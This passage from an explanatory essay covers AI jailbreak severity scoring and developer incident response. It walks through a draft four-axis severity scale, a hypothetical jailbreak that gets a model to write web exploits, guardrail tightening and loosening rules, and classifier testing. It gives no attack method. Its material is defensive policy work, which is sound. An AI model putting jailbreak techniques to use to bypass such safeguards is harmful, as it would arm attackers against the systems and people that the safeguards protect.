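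Restoring a group's access can go wrong as well, as it did for some Daybreak users after OpenAI's verification fault in August.

Withdrawing a model makes sense when it is doing harm by itself or when nobody can tell how far the problem extends. xAI was right to disable the Grok bot in July 2025, and should have done it sooner. OpenAI's autumn pause in training was also a withdrawal, but it affected the company's own researchers instead of customers.

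CNAS suggests a similar range of responses for the government: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and ending public access. It also suggests helping the likely targets defend themselves, which doesn't involve the model. This may be the most useful response if a jailbreak has already spread, because attackers keep whatever they got from the model before the fix.

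### Rating a jailbreak

In its June 30 post, Anthropic said it had begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Without one, developers had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent, and governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. Anthropic published a fuller draft in early July. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as a scoring model for discussions between companies and governments.

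The draft has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. Unreliable output lowers the score if it takes an expert to pick out the parts that work.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
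- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it's already public.

The scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

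The total sets the minimum for the final level, and reviewers can go higher but not lower. They might raise the level if the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another one.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in common logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have scored high because, in the example, no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

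#### An invented finding

Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that gets a public model to write working exploits for one common class of web software flaw.

| Axis | What the report shows | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Saves an expert several days; other public models get only partway | Fairly high |
| Breadth | One class of flaw, but many websites have it | Moderate |
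| Ease of weaponization | Takes a day of skilled prompting and many retries | Low |
| Discoverability | A trusted researcher is keeping it confidential | Zero |

I expect this would rate about CJS-2, medium. The developer has some time, so it could widen the margin around web exploits that afternoon, train a precise block over the next two weeks and leave everything else unchanged. Suspending the model would be disproportionate.

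If somebody posted the technique on a forum, the discoverability score would go from zero to the maximum, and the developer might have to send all exploit-related requests to a weaker model that night. If a rival publicly released a model that could write the same exploits, the gain would fall to zero and the finding would drop to CJS-0. Either event would change the score without changing how the jailbreak works, so the developer should rescore an open finding whenever one of them happens.

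#### From a level to a response

Anthropic makes its firmest commitment for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For less severe findings, a developer could sensibly leave CJS-0 alone, fix CJS-1 at the next scheduled retraining, start work on a specific block for CJS-2, and widen the margin immediately for CJS-3. It could reserve suspension and withdrawal for CJS-4, or for cases where a narrower response has failed.

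The scale probably wouldn't have settled the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the first axis, capability gain. By Anthropic's account, the gain was zero, so the finding was CJS-0. Officials who believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities would have scored it much higher.

Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that laboratories listen but contest the severity of findings, set their own timelines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Publishing the scoring rules is better than grading reports against rules the researcher can't see, but the developer still judges its own safeguards and has an obvious interest in a low score.

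CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. This would measure capability gain directly, and it's the best remedy I've seen for a dispute like June's. CNAS also proposes slightly different axes, including depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that keeps working throughout a long agentic task. Anthropic's draft covers depth only indirectly, under breadth, though an agent that carries out a whole attack is surely more dangerous than one bad reply.

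In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Forum's system grades capability gain, scope and how easily an attacker can deploy the jailbreak, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. An industry-wide scale is more likely to be used than one company's draft, but someone other than the developer still needs to check the scores.

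### Who may tighten and who may loosen

Tightening a guardrail requires different rules from loosening one, because users soon complain when a guardrail is too strict but rarely when it is too loose.

A developer could therefore let one person on call tighten the safeguards, but require two people and a test to loosen them. One of the two should come from outside the team whose product is losing customers. The person on call also needs to know that stopping is the expected choice, because even a 35-second halt system like OpenAI's does nothing unless someone gives the order.

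Tightening guardrails can also cause harm. A hospital responding to ransomware may be using the model to read its logs, and an overnight block on cyber requests would cut off that help just when the hospital needs it. The on-call engineer should choose from a few strict settings that the developer has already tested. Broader measures, such as withdrawing the model, should be decided by a named executive who can be reached at night.

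In June, the government could require the suspension, and Anthropic couldn't end it alone. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set out in law and based on technical grounds. It has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing. Both steps should help officials evaluate a narrow fix before they ask for a broad one.

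The invented bank has fewer options. It can't restore a suspended model, but it can prepare a stricter chat guardrail in advance, approve it as version 8 and switch to it within minutes. It should also test its chat on a second model. If the bank's only model had been Fable 5, its customers would have had no chat for at least 19 days, and longer if the bank bought the model through a cloud platform that restored access later.

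### Expiry dates and the test before returning

Emergency settings tend to stay in place after the emergency ends. Whoever loosens one will be blamed if something goes wrong the next day, while the harm from keeping it is spread thinly over many users. Anthropic did loosen its cyber safeguards, but customers had no date to plan around.

Setting a fixed date means somebody has to decide whether to keep the tight setting. The old setting shouldn't return automatically on that date, because the jailbreak may still work. For a widened margin, two weeks seems about right. The developer then scores the finding again and tests the fix. If the fix passes, the margin returns to its earlier width. If it fails, someone has to renew the tight setting for another two weeks and record why. If nobody has run the test by the fixed date, the tight setting should stay and someone should tell the named executive.

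The test should cover the reported technique, variations on it, and a large set of harmless requests. To be 95% confident that a classifier blocks at least 99% of attempts of one kind, a tester needs 299 independent attempts with no successes, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one attempt succeeds, the total needed rises to about 473. Tests of this size are practical, but they don't measure how well the classifier blocks an attacker who changes the approach, so skilled people should also spend a few days trying to get around the fix.

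Testing harmless requests shows how much the fix increases over-refusal. A developer that publishes a block rate of over 99% should publish the change in over-refusal next to it, measured on the same day. The tester should also repeat a few checks on each cloud platform, since a fix can reach different platforms at different times.

The new classifier usually stays after an incident, so the system rarely returns to the exact configuration it had before. Somebody has to approve the resulting configuration as the new baseline. Otherwise, drift checks will keep flagging the live system for differing from the old configuration, and an engineer who clears the alarm by restoring that configuration would reopen the jailbreak.

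### Keeping defenders' access

Defenders need the permissive configuration most when attackers have found something new. In June they lost it along with everyone else, even though Anthropic had vetted the Glasswing members. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back five days before the public got Fable 5, but international partners waited longer.

Restoring access for the vetted users first was right, and a developer can plan for it. Each configuration should have its own classifier settings and switch, so that tightening one doesn't affect the others. The developer should know who the vetted users are, which country each organization is in and, for the most permissive tiers, the names of the people using them. It could then comply with an order about one group without cutting off the rest.

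Which configuration to tighten depends on what went wrong. A jailbreak of the public model is no reason to restrict vetted users who already work without the bypassed safeguards. When outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's account, the permissive configuration needed locking down, but the restrictions didn't need to affect customers on ordinary models. Similarly, the bank should attach an emergency guardrail only to the accounts that serve customers, so its fraud analysts can keep working during a wave of fraud.

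Separate settings won't help if the fault is in the weights the two configurations share, or if an order names both models. A security team that depends on Mythos should therefore get approved for another developer's program before it needs one, because identity and suitability checks are hard to rush during an attack. It should also keep its ordinary scanners and enough staff who can work without the model.
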